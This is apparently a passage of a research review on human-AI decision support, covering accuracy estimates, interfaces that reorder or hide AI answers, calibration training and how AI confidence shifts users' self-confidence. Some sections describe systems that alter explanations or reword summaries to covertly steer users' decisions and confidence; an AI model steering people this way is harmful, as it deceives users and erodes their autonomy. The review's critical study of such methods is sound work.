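People with higher average estimates were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.48). With only 30 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.72. The correlation also compares people rather than cases, so it can't show whether the system can predict which profiles a given person will get wrong.

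A second test addresses that question more directly, using only complementary cases, where either the person or the AI is right but not both. The method picked the right party in 76.4% of them, compared with 66.7% for a simpler rule that trusts the AI whenever its confidence is above 70%, and an expected 50% for choosing at random. But the test didn't include a rule based on people's stated confidence, so it doesn't show that the system estimates people's accuracy better than they do.

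The improvement is also smaller than it looks. Judging by the accuracy figures from the main experiment, described below, only about six of its 20 profiles were complementary for a typical person. Choosing correctly in 76.4% of those six cases instead of 66.7% adds about 0.6 correct answers. Someone who always followed the party with the higher estimate would score about 79% overall, compared with about 86% for someone who always knew whom to trust.

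Some of the method's success may come from the neighbours' incomes rather than from information about the user. Suppose her rules give "over $50,000" for all ten neighbours, and eight of them did earn that much. Her estimated accuracy is high because those eight incomes support her answer, but a program with no information about her could have reached the same answer from the same ten people. When she disagrees with the AI, the estimate therefore works partly as a second forecast, supporting either her answer or the AI's. A fair test would give another group of participants that forecast without any estimate of their own accuracy.

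### Three interfaces

Ma and colleagues tried three ways of using the estimates:

- **Both numbers.** Two gauges show the user's correctness likelihood and the AI's, with a sentence saying which is higher. The AI's answer appears below them.
- **Changed order.** If the user is likelier to be right, she answers first and then sees the AI's answer. If the AI is likelier to be right, its answer appears at once.
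- **Hidden answer.** The user always sees which facts pushed the AI towards its answer. She sees the answer itself only if the AI is likelier to be right.

The second and third interfaces rely on people's tendency to anchor on advice they see early. The system allows this anchoring when the AI seems to be the better judge and tries to prevent it when the user seems to be.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants, who all lived in the United States and had at least a bachelor's degree. Everyone judged 20 profiles alone and edited their rules. They then judged 20 more, either alone, with the AI's answer and confidence, or with one of the three new interfaces. The AI was right on 14 of the second 20, and its confidence was well calibrated.

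| Group | Accuracy | p-value against "AI confidence" |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 72.1% | – |
| AI confidence | 72.0% | – |
| Both numbers | 75.8% | 0.078 |
| Changed order | 76.7% | 0.027 |
| Hidden answer | 75.4% | 0.078 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the interface had no effect. Only the changed order had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the other two results are marginal. Even the best interface led to only about one more right answer in every 20. All three groups averaged higher than both people alone and the AI alone (70%), so they achieved complementary performance. But the AI was slightly less accurate than its users, and the interfaces might help less when people work with a much better one.

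The gain came mainly from the six profiles on which the AI was wrong. Participants gave the AI's wrong answer less often with the hidden answer (p < 0.001) and the changed order (p = 0.017) than with AI confidence alone. The reduction with both numbers was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). When the AI was right, these groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with it. The new interfaces therefore seem to have reduced over-reliance without clearly increasing under-reliance.

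AI confidence is most misleading when the AI is confident and wrong. In such cases, people were significantly more accurate when they saw both numbers or had the changed order. This is the effect the method should have, but there were only two such profiles and everyone saw the same two, so a different pair might have given a different result.

Hiding the AI's answer also did some harm. On the six profiles where the AI was unsure but right, people in that group were less accurate than those who saw its answer and confidence (p = 0.032). Ma and colleagues suggest that these people had got used to working without the AI and become sceptical of it.

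*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that hid the AI's answer from clinicians when the AI was unsure, without estimating the clinicians' own chances of being right. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time alone, 50% with an inaccurate AI, and 55% when the system hid the answers the AI was unsure about. Hiding answers also led to more false negatives, in which a clinician fails to treat a patient who needs treatment.

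### Doubt and false confidence

Of the people who saw both numbers, 23% doubted the estimate of their own accuracy and 25% said they ignored it. One participant objected, "The AI did not actually know about me". Ma and colleagues recommend explaining the method better, but some doubt was reasonable, because in the earlier test the estimates had wrongly favoured the person or the AI in about a quarter of complementary cases.

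Users may do worse by trusting a wrong estimate of their accuracy than by ignoring a good one. If the system wrongly rates a user as more likely to be right than the AI and she trusts it, she will keep her own answer when she should switch, and her overconfidence will seem to have objective support. In the experiment, 32% of the people who saw both numbers said they followed whichever was higher, so such errors would directly affect many users.

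Showing people an estimate of how likely they are to be right can also mislead them when they agree with the AI. Eight participants said that a high estimate made them more confident in answers that matched the AI's, although they and the AI could be making the same mistake. Five said that low estimates made them doubt themselves, which is useful only if the estimates are accurate.

### Hidden steering

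Ma and colleagues suggest avoiding false precision by leaving out the percentages and using the estimates to adapt the interface, as the changed order and hidden answer do. But a user may not notice that the system has reordered the screens based on its estimate of how likely she is to be right, whereas she could dispute a number she was shown. Participants found the estimates more acceptable with the changed order than with both numbers shown, and their sense of autonomy did not differ significantly between the interfaces. These results are only mildly reassuring, because people can't object to influence they haven't noticed.

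In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) show that altering an AI's explanations can influence people's decisions even when its answers stay the same. They trained a model on the decisions of 272 people to predict how users respond to explanations, then used it to alter the explanations shown to nearly 600 others and push them towards particular decisions.

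When the explanations were altered to help users, accuracy rose significantly in three of four tasks, including the income task. When they were altered to create bias, for example by making men look like high earners and women like low earners, decisions became significantly less fair in three tasks. Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the ordinary ones.

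Li and Yin's altered explanations misrepresented the AI's reasoning, which is more deceptive than changing whether the user or the AI answers first. But both techniques depend on a model of how the user decides, and users can't tell from the screen what the system's owner wants. A system could show users why the AI's answer is missing and let them request it. That would address much of the objection, though some of the benefit might disappear if users always requested the answer.

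### Learning about a user as she works

The method of Ma and colleagues also needs a lot of past data. The user must first make 20 decisions alone, and the system needs similar cases with known answers. The system never updated a user's rules, so it would miss any improvement in her judgment. The known answers can also go out of date. The income records are from the 1990s, so they would be a poor guide to how well someone judges salaries today. If-then rules are also better suited to cases described by five simple facts than to an X-ray or a page of text.

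*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that needs no past decisions because it learns about each user as she works. It starts by assuming a 50% chance of error with every kind of help, including no help. After each decision, it records whether she was right. For the next case, it finds similar ones she has already done, calculates how often she was wrong with each kind of help, and usually offers the kind with the lowest error rate. Sometimes it tries another kind to learn more.

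They tested it with 80 people. On a picture task, people using one version of the system made significantly fewer errors than people given any fixed arrangement. But the researchers had blurred the pictures so that the best kind of help depended on the animal shown, and only five people used each version. The result mostly shows that the system can learn which help suits which picture, rather than that it can detect differences between users.

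The second task used exam questions on four subjects, where people's knowledge did differ. The system often withheld a language model's answers on mathematics, the model's weak subject, from people who were good at it. Overall, though, they did no better than people who always saw the model's answers.

In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) apply a similar learning method to decisions recorded in three earlier studies. For each case, their algorithm estimates the best answer and then marks the person's and the AI's answers as trustworthy or not. Its choices earned 10–38% more reward than the original decisions.

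These gains are probably overstated. Henrique and Santos tried three algorithms, a different one performed best on each dataset, and some of the others did worse than the original participants. On one dataset, the best algorithm was right 94–96% of the time about whether someone wanted a second date, compared with 70% for the original AI, most likely because the same dates came up repeatedly and the algorithm learned their outcomes. No live users saw the recommendations, so we don't know from this study whether people would have followed them.

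Both systems need the right answer soon after each decision. That is possible in a quiz, but a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

### Predicting whether advice will help

Knowing that the AI is likelier to be right still doesn't settle whether to show its answer, because people may use it badly. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate the effect of showing it:

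value of advice = chance of error without it − chance of error with it

Suppose people misjudge 30% of one kind of email on their own and 22% with AI advice. The advice lowers their error rate by 8 percentage points, so the system should show it. If they misjudge 15% of another kind on their own and 21% with advice, showing it raises their error rate by 6 points, even if the AI is slightly more accurate than they are.

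In the data that Giacchetta and colleagues used to develop their system, people sorting genuine emails from fraudulent ones were right about 79% of the time alone and 76% with advice. Showing advice on the hardest emails didn't help, because advice doesn't necessarily improve decisions in hard cases. Showing it only where the system predicted a benefit raised accuracy to about 81% in a simulation.

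*From Text to Trust* (2025) applies the same idea to analyses written by a language model. Its system predicts how each analysis would affect the user's decision and chooses which to show. Participants were more accurate and relied less on wrong advice with this system than with other ways of choosing analyses.

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two experiments with 545 people, who each judged 20 emails or distorted photographs. For some participants, the system controlled when advice appeared. Others could ask for it, up to the same limit of 6 or 14 cases. The experiments therefore compared the system's estimates with people's own sense of when they needed help.

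| | System chooses | Person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on photographs | 80% | 77% |
| Accuracy on emails | 82% | 83% |
| Followed the advice on photographs | 91% | 93% |
| Followed the advice on emails | 85% | 96% |

The system did better on photographs (p = 0.025), but the difference on emails was not significant. People followed advice on emails less often when they hadn't asked for it, which may have cancelled out the benefit of better timing. Applying the AI's answer automatically whenever the system chose to show it would have raised accuracy on emails from 82% to 85%.

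However, the system estimated the errors of an average person, not those of the individual user. Someone unusually good at spotting fraudulent emails would have received advice on the same emails as someone unusually bad at it. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* considers whether a system could predict a user's self-confidence from the task and her traits. A system that also estimated her individual accuracy could identify the cases where she is likely to be overconfident.

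## Training people to judge their own accuracy

A system can estimate how likely a user is to be right, but the user may not believe the estimate. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma and colleagues instead tried to make people better judges of their own accuracy. They argue that this leaves users more freedom than their earlier system, which nudged people by changing the interface. All three of the paper's experiments used the income task.

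### When confidence matches correctness

Ma and colleagues sort people's answers by whether confidence was high or low and whether the answer was right. Confidence matches correctness when a confident answer is right or an unsure answer is wrong. They label a confident wrong answer over-confident and an unsure right answer under-confident. They label the AI's answers the same way.

When a person and an AI disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. There are then four possibilities:

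| | AI's confidence matches | AI's confidence misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Person's confidence matches | Whoever is right is confident, and the other is unsure | Both are confident or both are unsure |
| Person's confidence misleads | Both are confident or both are unsure | Whoever is wrong is confident, and the other is unsure |

Following the more confident party always works in the top left cell and always fails in the bottom right. In the other two cells, the labels "high" and "low" are too coarse to show whether it will work.

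These labels don't measure calibration. The AI in the first experiment was well calibrated, but its confidence was misleading on 7 of the 20 profiles. It was unsure but right on six, and confident but wrong on one.

Better calibration can produce more mismatches between confidence and correctness. Suppose someone is right 65% of the time, can't tell which of her answers are right, and always says she is 90% sure. The mismatches are the 35% of answers that are wrong. If she learns to say 65%, she becomes perfectly calibrated. But if high confidence starts at 75%, as it did for the AI, all her answers now count as unsure, and the mismatches are the 65% that are right.

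In the first experiment, as described earlier, poor calibration correlated with both under-reliance and over-reliance. When people who saw the AI's confidence disagreed with the AI, they also ended up with a wrong answer more often if their own confidence had been misleading. Ma and colleagues take these results as evidence that misplaced confidence leads people to use advice badly.

However, the same pattern would appear in someone who ignored advice completely. If she disagreed with the AI 100 times, felt confident in 70 of those cases and unsure in 30, and was right half the time in each group, her confidence would be misleading in 50 cases (35 confident wrong answers and 15 unsure right ones). She would get 35 of those 50 wrong, or 70%. In the other 50 (35 confident right answers and 15 unsure wrong ones), she would get 15 wrong, or 30%.

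### Considering the opposite, betting and feedback

In the second experiment, 241 people judged profiles without an AI. Everyone began with ten ordinary profiles and finished with a main set of 20. A control group of 62 simply gave answers and confidence ratings throughout. The others used one of three methods:

- In the main set, 57 people considered the opposite. Before rating their confidence, they named facts that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
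- Another 67 could bet up to 10 coins on each answer before rating their confidence. They started with 200 coins, worth $1, and didn't see their balance change.
- The remaining 55 got calibration feedback on 20 extra profiles before the main set. After each one, they saw the right answer and whether they had been over-confident, under-confident or neither. They then saw a summary of their accuracy and average confidence, with a chart comparing the two at five levels of confidence.

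| Compared with the control group | Calibration error | Accuracy | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Lower | Higher | More mentally demanding and complex |
| Betting | No significant difference | Higher | No worse experience reported |
| Calibration feedback | Lower | Higher | No worse experience reported, but 20 extra profiles |

People in the control group were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than did people who had considered the opposite or received feedback. People who need this training may therefore be unlikely to ask for it.

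Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed to improve calibration because the coins were worth too little. The betting rule also gave people no reason to distinguish weak from strong confidence. Someone with probability p of being right wins, on average, her stake × (2p − 1). With a 10-coin bet, that is 1 coin if she is 55% sure and 9 coins if she is 95% sure, so she should bet the maximum in both cases.

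Considering the opposite has had mixed results. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes a 1980 experiment in which writing down reasons for and against each answer reduced overconfidence. A 1982 forecasting experiment showed no such benefit, and other attempts to repeat the result failed and went unpublished.

The calibration errors could have fallen without any change in confidence, because accuracy also rose. If average confidence stays at 80% while accuracy rises from 68% to 74%, overconfidence falls from 12 points to 6.

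The feedback on individual profiles could also mislead people. A calibrated person who says 60% is right six times in ten, and each of those times she would read that she was under-confident. The final chart was a better guide in principle, but it spread 20 answers over five levels, an average of only four per level.

### Feedback followed by AI advice

The third experiment tested whether calibration feedback helps people use an AI. Of the 117 participants, 57 got the feedback session and 60 did not. Everyone then judged 20 profiles, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer and confidence. The AI was right 75% of the time.

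| Measure | Effect of the feedback session |
|---|---|
| Calibration error | Lower |
| Accuracy of first and final answers | Higher |
| Following the more confident party in disagreements | More often |
| Switching to the AI's answer | No significant difference |
| Under-reliance | Lower |
| Over-reliance | No significant difference |
| Final accuracy after an initial disagreement | No significant difference |

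The fall in under-reliance doesn't by itself show that people used advice better, because more accurate first answers lower this measure even if people use advice exactly as before. Final accuracy after a disagreement with the AI, a stricter test, did not improve.

People who had received feedback got 78% of their first answers right, more than the AI did. Their final answers were also more accurate than the AI's, which Ma and colleagues see as a sign that feedback could help achieve complementary performance. But these were not significantly more accurate than their first answers, so people might have done just as well without the AI.

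The more direct evidence is that participants more often followed whichever party was more confident, themselves or the AI. Even this could happen without any change in how people use advice, if feedback made them more confident. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 27% of disagreements. Switching at random at that rate, they would have followed the more confident party 45% of the time if they were more confident than the AI in 40% of disagreements, and 55% of the time if they were more confident in 60%.

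Feedback reduced errors when the AI's confidence matched its correctness but increased them when it didn't. The AI's 75% accuracy suggests that the profiles followed the same pattern as in the first experiment. If so, the AI was right but unsure in six of the seven mismatched cases, and the extra errors would have come mostly from people rejecting good advice because the AI showed low confidence. Practice at guessing incomes wouldn't obviously cause this, so the extra errors are some evidence that feedback did make people pay more attention to confidence.

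In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants who got immediate feedback learned to correct for misleading AI confidence, whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident, or more confident when it was less accurate. That skill would help less with a calibrated AI, because when it shows 60% confidence, people can't tell from that number which six answers in ten are right.

### Better calibration or more practice

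People in the feedback group saw the right answers to 20 extra profiles, so they may simply have learned more about who earns over $50,000. They may also have become more careful. In the second experiment, considering the opposite and betting each raised accuracy, though neither method showed people any answers.

Two more groups would help separate these explanations. The first group would judge the same 20 extra profiles and see the right answers, but receive no information about their confidence. If they later did as well as the feedback group, practice would be enough to explain the gain. The second group would judge the extra profiles and see only a summary of their calibration. Any advantage they had over a group that judged the profiles with no feedback would come from the calibration information.

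Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, used a similar design. They asked 84 students to judge which of two historical periods works of art came from. Between two sets of 100 slides, some students saw a chart of their calibration and got advice on it, some attended a lecture on art history, and the rest did an unrelated task. These are the results for the harder slides:

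| Before → after | Calibration feedback | Art lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Overconfidence, in points | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence, mainly because students stopped claiming to be certain, but it barely changed their accuracy and didn't improve their discrimination. The lecture made students much more accurate, but their confidence rose just as much. On the easier slides, confidence rose more than accuracy, so overconfidence grew from 4 points to 11.

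The accuracy gain in the income experiments does not seem to have come from information about confidence. The cause of the better calibration is less clear. Stone and Opel describe an earlier experiment in which training on handwriting samples improved both accuracy and calibration, so task practice sometimes helps with both.

Sieck and Arkes's experiments come closest to showing that correcting people's confidence changes how they use advice. Participants read five facts about a potential juror, such as age and churchgoing, and predicted whether that person thought terminally ill patients should be free to end their own lives. They could click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation, which was right in 74% of the cases the researchers had set aside for the experiments.

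In the first experiment, seeing the right answers to 120 cases didn't make people more accurate or less overconfident, so it is uncertain how much 20 answers could have taught people about incomes. In the second experiment, simple charts of participants' confidence and accuracy didn't reduce overconfidence either.

The third experiment used more demanding feedback. After 60 cases, half of the 75 participants saw a chart of their average confidence and accuracy. They then had to enter both figures from memory and say by how much they should adjust their confidence. They never saw the right answer to any case. Everyone could consult the equation in the next 60 cases:

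| | No feedback | Demanding feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation's prediction | 48% | 68% |
| Gave the same answer as the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Right answers | 64% | 68% |
| Overconfidence, in points | 10 | 6 |

Participants weren't given the right answers, so practice with them can't explain these gains. But the feedback didn't help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Most participants were overconfident, so they may have used the equation more only because the feedback made them less sure of themselves. The age-guessing experiment has the same ambiguity. Even after the feedback, participants thought they had been right in 54% of their disagreements with the equation, when they had been right in about 20%.

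People can come to use advice more without becoming less confident. In the second experiment, Sieck and Arkes occasionally asked some participants whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. These participants later consulted the equation more often, although their overconfidence did not fall.

### What older training achieved

In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), *Training for calibration*, participants completed 11 sessions of 200 judgments, with detailed feedback after each session. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. One session can therefore be enough, but its 200 answers measure someone's calibration much more precisely than the 20 in the income experiments.

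Training has been less successful at teaching people which of their answers to doubt. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and gave them feedback before three of the sessions. Feedback on calibration improved their calibration, but Stone and Opel report that feedback on discrimination improved nothing.

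A more recent experiment seemed to do better. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) trained 61 people over eight sessions to judge which of two images was brighter. They adjusted the difficulty to keep accuracy near 75%, so that better performance on the task couldn't be mistaken for better self-knowledge. One group earned points for performance on the task, and the other for confidence that matched whether their answers were correct. The second group's confidence became more accurate, even on a memory task they hadn't trained on.

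The scoring may have contributed to this result. It treated the lowest of four confidence ratings as a 0% chance of being right, although someone guessing between two images is right half the time. People could therefore earn more points just by avoiding the lowest rating.

de Gardelle, Faivre and colleagues, in *Role of feedback on metacognitive training*, argued that inconsistent instructions and problems with the rewards were enough to explain the apparent benefit. When Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, corrected both problems in a new experiment, they found moderate evidence that the training had no effect.

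Results from tasks closer to everyday work are also mixed. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes 153 business students who forecast American football results over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging training modestly reduced their overconfidence. But in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, feedback did not improve the calibration of 69 trainee doctors and left them more underconfident about cases they had diagnosed correctly.

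Overconfident people can often learn to state lower confidence on a familiar kind of question, but there is little good evidence that this helps them recognise which of their answers are wrong. Lower confidence may still be useful when an AI is clearly better than its users, because it makes them more willing to switch to the AI's answer. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) makes a broader claim than the experiments support, comparing calibration to physical fitness, which people can build through habit, feedback and repetition.

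### Raising or lowering confidence on purpose

Calibration training aims to match people's confidence to their accuracy. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* instead proposes shifting confidence to whatever level would lead to a better decision. A system would lower someone's confidence when they are likely to reject good advice and raise it when they are likely to accept bad advice.

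In the experiment, 121 people read short summaries of companies' earnings calls and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over three days. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their own. The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's answer when their confidence was above or below the median:

| | High self-confidence | Low self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
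| Switched when the AI was right | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| Switched when the AI was wrong | 20.9% | 43.2% |

The paper reports that shaping could improve team performance by nearly 50%. That figure is the relative increase from 27.9% to 41.2% (13.3 percentage points), not a 50% gain in accuracy. It applies only to disagreements in which a confident person received correct advice. The researchers compared decisions that people already felt more or less sure about, rather than changing anyone's confidence, so the decisions may also have differed in other ways.

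To achieve the gains in both rows, the system would also have to identify when the AI was right, and then it could just give people the right answer. If it lowered people's confidence in every disagreement, they would accept more bad advice as well as more good advice. Even if confidence caused the whole difference in the table, lowering it every time would raise accuracy only if the AI was right in more than about 63% of disagreements.

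The researchers also tested whether a program could predict if someone's confidence would be high or low. Using facts about the person and the text, it was right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A system that relied on it would often try to raise confidence that was already high. The program's accuracy may be lower for new people, because the researchers seem to have split the data by decision rather than by person, so it could have learned from other decisions by the same people. Even a correct prediction that someone is confident doesn't show that she is overconfident.

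The proposed way to change confidence is to reword the text. Each summary had a positive, a neutral and a negative version with the same facts, and participants saw one at random. They were more confident after reading positive or negative versions than neutral ones. This is evidence that wording affects confidence, but the strength of the wording accounted for only about 5% of the variation in confidence (a correlation of 0.22). Wording can also change the reader's answer, since an upbeat summary may persuade them that the price will rise.

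Shaping would probably need much larger changes in confidence than training has produced. Calibration feedback lowered average confidence by about 6 points on the harder art slides, but moving people from the upper half of confidence ratings to the lower half would usually take a larger drop.

The level of self-confidence that best serves a system's purpose may be inaccurate, which raises an ethical problem. Suppose an investor correctly estimates that she is right 60% of the time, but still keeps her own answer too often when a more accurate AI disagrees. A system could make her switch by convincing her that she is only guessing. Her decisions might improve, but she would underestimate her own ability, and she might carry that doubt into decisions she makes without AI.

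The researchers kept the facts in each summary unchanged, but readers also treat tone as information about how a company is doing. If the system is wrong, the investor loses money.

The paper gives the example of financial experts who are right 65% of the time during extreme market events but lose confidence and follow an AI that is right only 55% of the time. It suggests rewriting the summaries to make the experts feel more confident. A system could instead show them both track records. This would give them a good reason to trust their own judgment and let them check whether the figures apply to the current case.

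## How an AI changes the confidence of the person it advises

An AI can change people's confidence even when nobody intends it to. This is a problem for the confidence gap, which is based on the assumption that a person's self-confidence is independent of the AI. Suppose a woman is right 64% of the time and is 70% sure on average, while a calibrated AI's confidence averages 80%, so the average gap is +10 points. If working with the AI raises her self-confidence to 78%, the gap falls to +2, although neither her accuracy nor the AI's has changed.

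When people make decisions in groups, their confidence levels tend to converge and stay closer together afterwards. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's self-confidence also moves towards an AI's.

### Before, during and after working with an AI

The 270 participants, all living in the United States, each judged 120 income profiles, first 40 alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. With the AI, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's, so the AI could affect their self-confidence only through earlier profiles. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 profiles, and its confidence averaged 80.4%.

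Three groups differed in how the final decision was made. In the first, the AI advised and the participant decided. In the second, the AI was a "peer", and the system took the more confident party's answer. In the third, the AI always decided and the participant only watched. Half of each group also learned after every profile which answers were right.

Li and colleagues measured how far each participant's average self-confidence was from 80.4%. This distance shrank once the AI appeared and stayed smaller after it had gone:

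| Change in distance, in standard deviations | While working with the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| Without feedback | −0.53 | −0.41 |
| With feedback | −0.32 | −0.18 (could be chance) |

The change of 0.42 standard deviations was small, roughly two percentage points. That estimate assumes the distance varied about as much in the other groups as among participants with an AI advisor, where its standard deviation was 5.2 points. The change was measured over the next 40 profiles in the same experiment, so we don't know whether it would last until the next day. The event planners who got advice from GPT-4 showed no lasting change in self-confidence, but they saw no confidence scores.

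Feedback probably weakened the effect because participants were right only 64% of the time. Seeing their mistakes would have lowered their confidence while the AI's 80% raised it. The effect did not differ significantly between the three ways of making the final decision, so watching the AI seems to have been enough to change participants' confidence.

The cause is uncertain because the experiment had no group that judged all 120 profiles without an AI. While working with the AI, 245 of the 270 participants had lower average confidence than it did, so anything that made people more confident, such as getting used to the task, would have moved most of them closer to the AI's average of 80.4%. Li and colleagues reply that some people who began above the AI's level became less confident. But people with unusually high averages on the first 40 profiles would tend to come down somewhat even without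 the AI, because of regression to the mean.

### Who becomes better calibrated

Moving towards the AI's confidence can improve or worsen a person's calibration, depending on where they start. Each hypothetical person below moves halfway to an AI whose confidence averages 80%. The last column shows how many participants were in each position while working with the AI.

| Starting position | Accuracy | Self-confidence | Miscalibration, in points | Participants |
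|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, below the AI | 64% | 72% → 76% | 8 → 12 | 201 |
| Overconfident, above the AI | 64% | 90% → 85% | 26 → 21 | 25 |
| Underconfident, below the AI | 72% | 66% → 73% | 6 → 1 | 44 |
| Underconfident, above the AI | 90% | 84% → 82% | 6 → 8 | 0 |

The underconfident person who starts at 66% benefits only if her confidence stops rising near her actual accuracy of 72%. If it rose to 80%, she would be overconfident by 8 points.

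Three quarters of the participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so Li and colleagues conclude that aligning with the AI's confidence harmed most people's calibration. Within this group, people closer to the AI's confidence had larger calibration errors (a correlation of 0.80 after adjusting for accuracy). However, this is nearly true by definition, because the group contains only people whose confidence lay between their own accuracy and the AI's confidence. At any given accuracy, being closer to the AI's confidence means having a larger calibration error.

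The correlation between people's accuracy and their self-confidence also fell, from 0.17 before the AI appeared to 0.06 with it and 0.03 afterwards, though that fall could be due to chance. If confidence did rise, calibration probably got worse, since accuracy stayed the same, but the experiment doesn't measure that harm very well.

Among participants with an AI advisor, those with larger calibration errors left more of their wrong answers uncorrected (a correlation of 0.34) and gave up fewer right ones (−0.23). Overconfidence would produce this pattern, but differences in accuracy may explain part of it, as with the similar correlations that Ma and colleagues found. Larger calibration errors correlated more strongly with lower final accuracy when the system automatically chose the more confident party's answer (−0.43, compared with −0.22 for the advisor). Under that rule, an overconfident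 participant's answer overrides the AI's even if she would rather follow its advice.

### One AI shown in three ways

A better test would vary only the AI confidence shown to people. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) did this with images of white blood cells. Some of the cells were blasts, immature cells that are a sign of cancer when there are too many.

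The 300 participants were novices. They looked at 40 examples and then went through three phases:

1. They judged the probability that each of 100 cells was a blast, and saw the right answer each time.
2. They judged another 100 cells and saw the AI's prediction after each one instead of the right answer.
3. They judged new cells with neither feedback nor AI, for a possible $4 bonus that depended on their Brier score.

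Everyone read that the AI was about 94% accurate and got predictions from the same model; only the display differed. The original display showed the model's own probabilities, which were too close to 50% given its accuracy, because its developers had trained it to predict the average probability that skilled people gave each cell. The recalibrated display corrected this by showing much more extreme probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for over 80% of cells. The categorical display showed only "blast" or "non-blast".

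| Display | Participants' calibration error, first → last phase | Slope, first → last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Original (cautious) | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.29 → 0.55 |
| Recalibrated (certain) | 0.062, no clear change | 0.28, no clear change |
| Categorical | 0.067, no clear change | 0.29 → 0.33 |

The calibration error here is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual share of blasts. Its square root, which gives the typical difference in percentage points, fell from about 25 to 20 for people who saw the cautious display. The cautious display's own calibration error was 0.036, compared with 0.005 for the recalibrated one, so people's calibration improved only with the worse-calibrated display.

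### Over-extremity

The slope in the table measures over-extremity, the tendency to state probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than one's knowledge justifies. Hegeman and colleagues estimated it with this model:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α × ln(x / (1 − x)) + β

Here x is the probability that a participant states and P is the actual share of blasts among cells given that probability. The slope α is 1 for someone with the right amount of certainty and below 1 for someone who is too certain. The constant β captures a general tendency to call too many or too few cells blasts, which was slight in this experiment. Setting it to zero gives:

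| Stated probability | Actual share at slope 0.29 | Actual share at slope 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 61% |
| 90% | 65% | 77% |
| 99% | 79% | 93% |

At the start, when participants were 90% certain that a cell was a blast, they were right only about two thirds of the time, even though they had just seen the right answer after every cell. The cautious display removed much of this overconfidence, but not all of it.

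They could have improved in this way without learning anything about individual cells. Someone who halves her log-odds, for example, now says about 91% where she used to say 99%, and 75% where she used to say 90%. She is better calibrated, but her answers rank in the same order of confidence as before, so she is no better at telling which cells are blasts or which of her answers to doubt.

This seems to be mostly what happened. Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. People's probabilities distinguished blasts from other cells slightly better with the cautious display, but this improvement was not clearly larger than in the other groups. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers rescaled each person's probabilities to correct for being too extreme, which cancels any uniform change in certainty. Very little improvement remained,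 and it was about the same in every group, including the one that had never seen a probability.

Noticing that an AI's confidence is often 70% is easier than working out which features of a cell lead to that figure, and participants had only 100 cells to learn from. Calibration feedback can similarly lower people's confidence without teaching them which answers are wrong.

All three groups saw the same AI answers, so differences in how often the AI agreed with them can't explain the results. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than Li and colleagues' that displayed confidence influences self-confidence. But the results don't show that people simply move towards whatever confidence level they see. Slightly over half of participants' first-phase judgments were between 10% and 90%, so people who saw the certain display had room to become more extreme, but they didn't. Perhaps 100 rounds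 of feedback had already taught them that they weren't accurate enough to justify more extreme judgments.

The last phase directly followed the AI phase, and participants may partly have copied how the AI used the percentage scale without feeling any less sure. Testing them a week later, on a different task or with bets instead of percentages, would help settle this.

### Agreement and contradiction

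Advice also changes how sure people feel about the case they are judging. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people each read eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each description, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. An AI voice then recommended a diagnosis, and they chose and rated again. The researchers had scripted the voice to agree with each participant in four cases and disagree in the other four.

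Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement raised their average confidence by 0.96 points, from 4.46 to 5.42, while contradiction lowered it by only 0.09. Whether the AI's voice sounded human or machine-like made no detectable difference.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the difference between 0.96 and 0.09 as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. But the 0.09 combines two opposite changes. People who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident, and people who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

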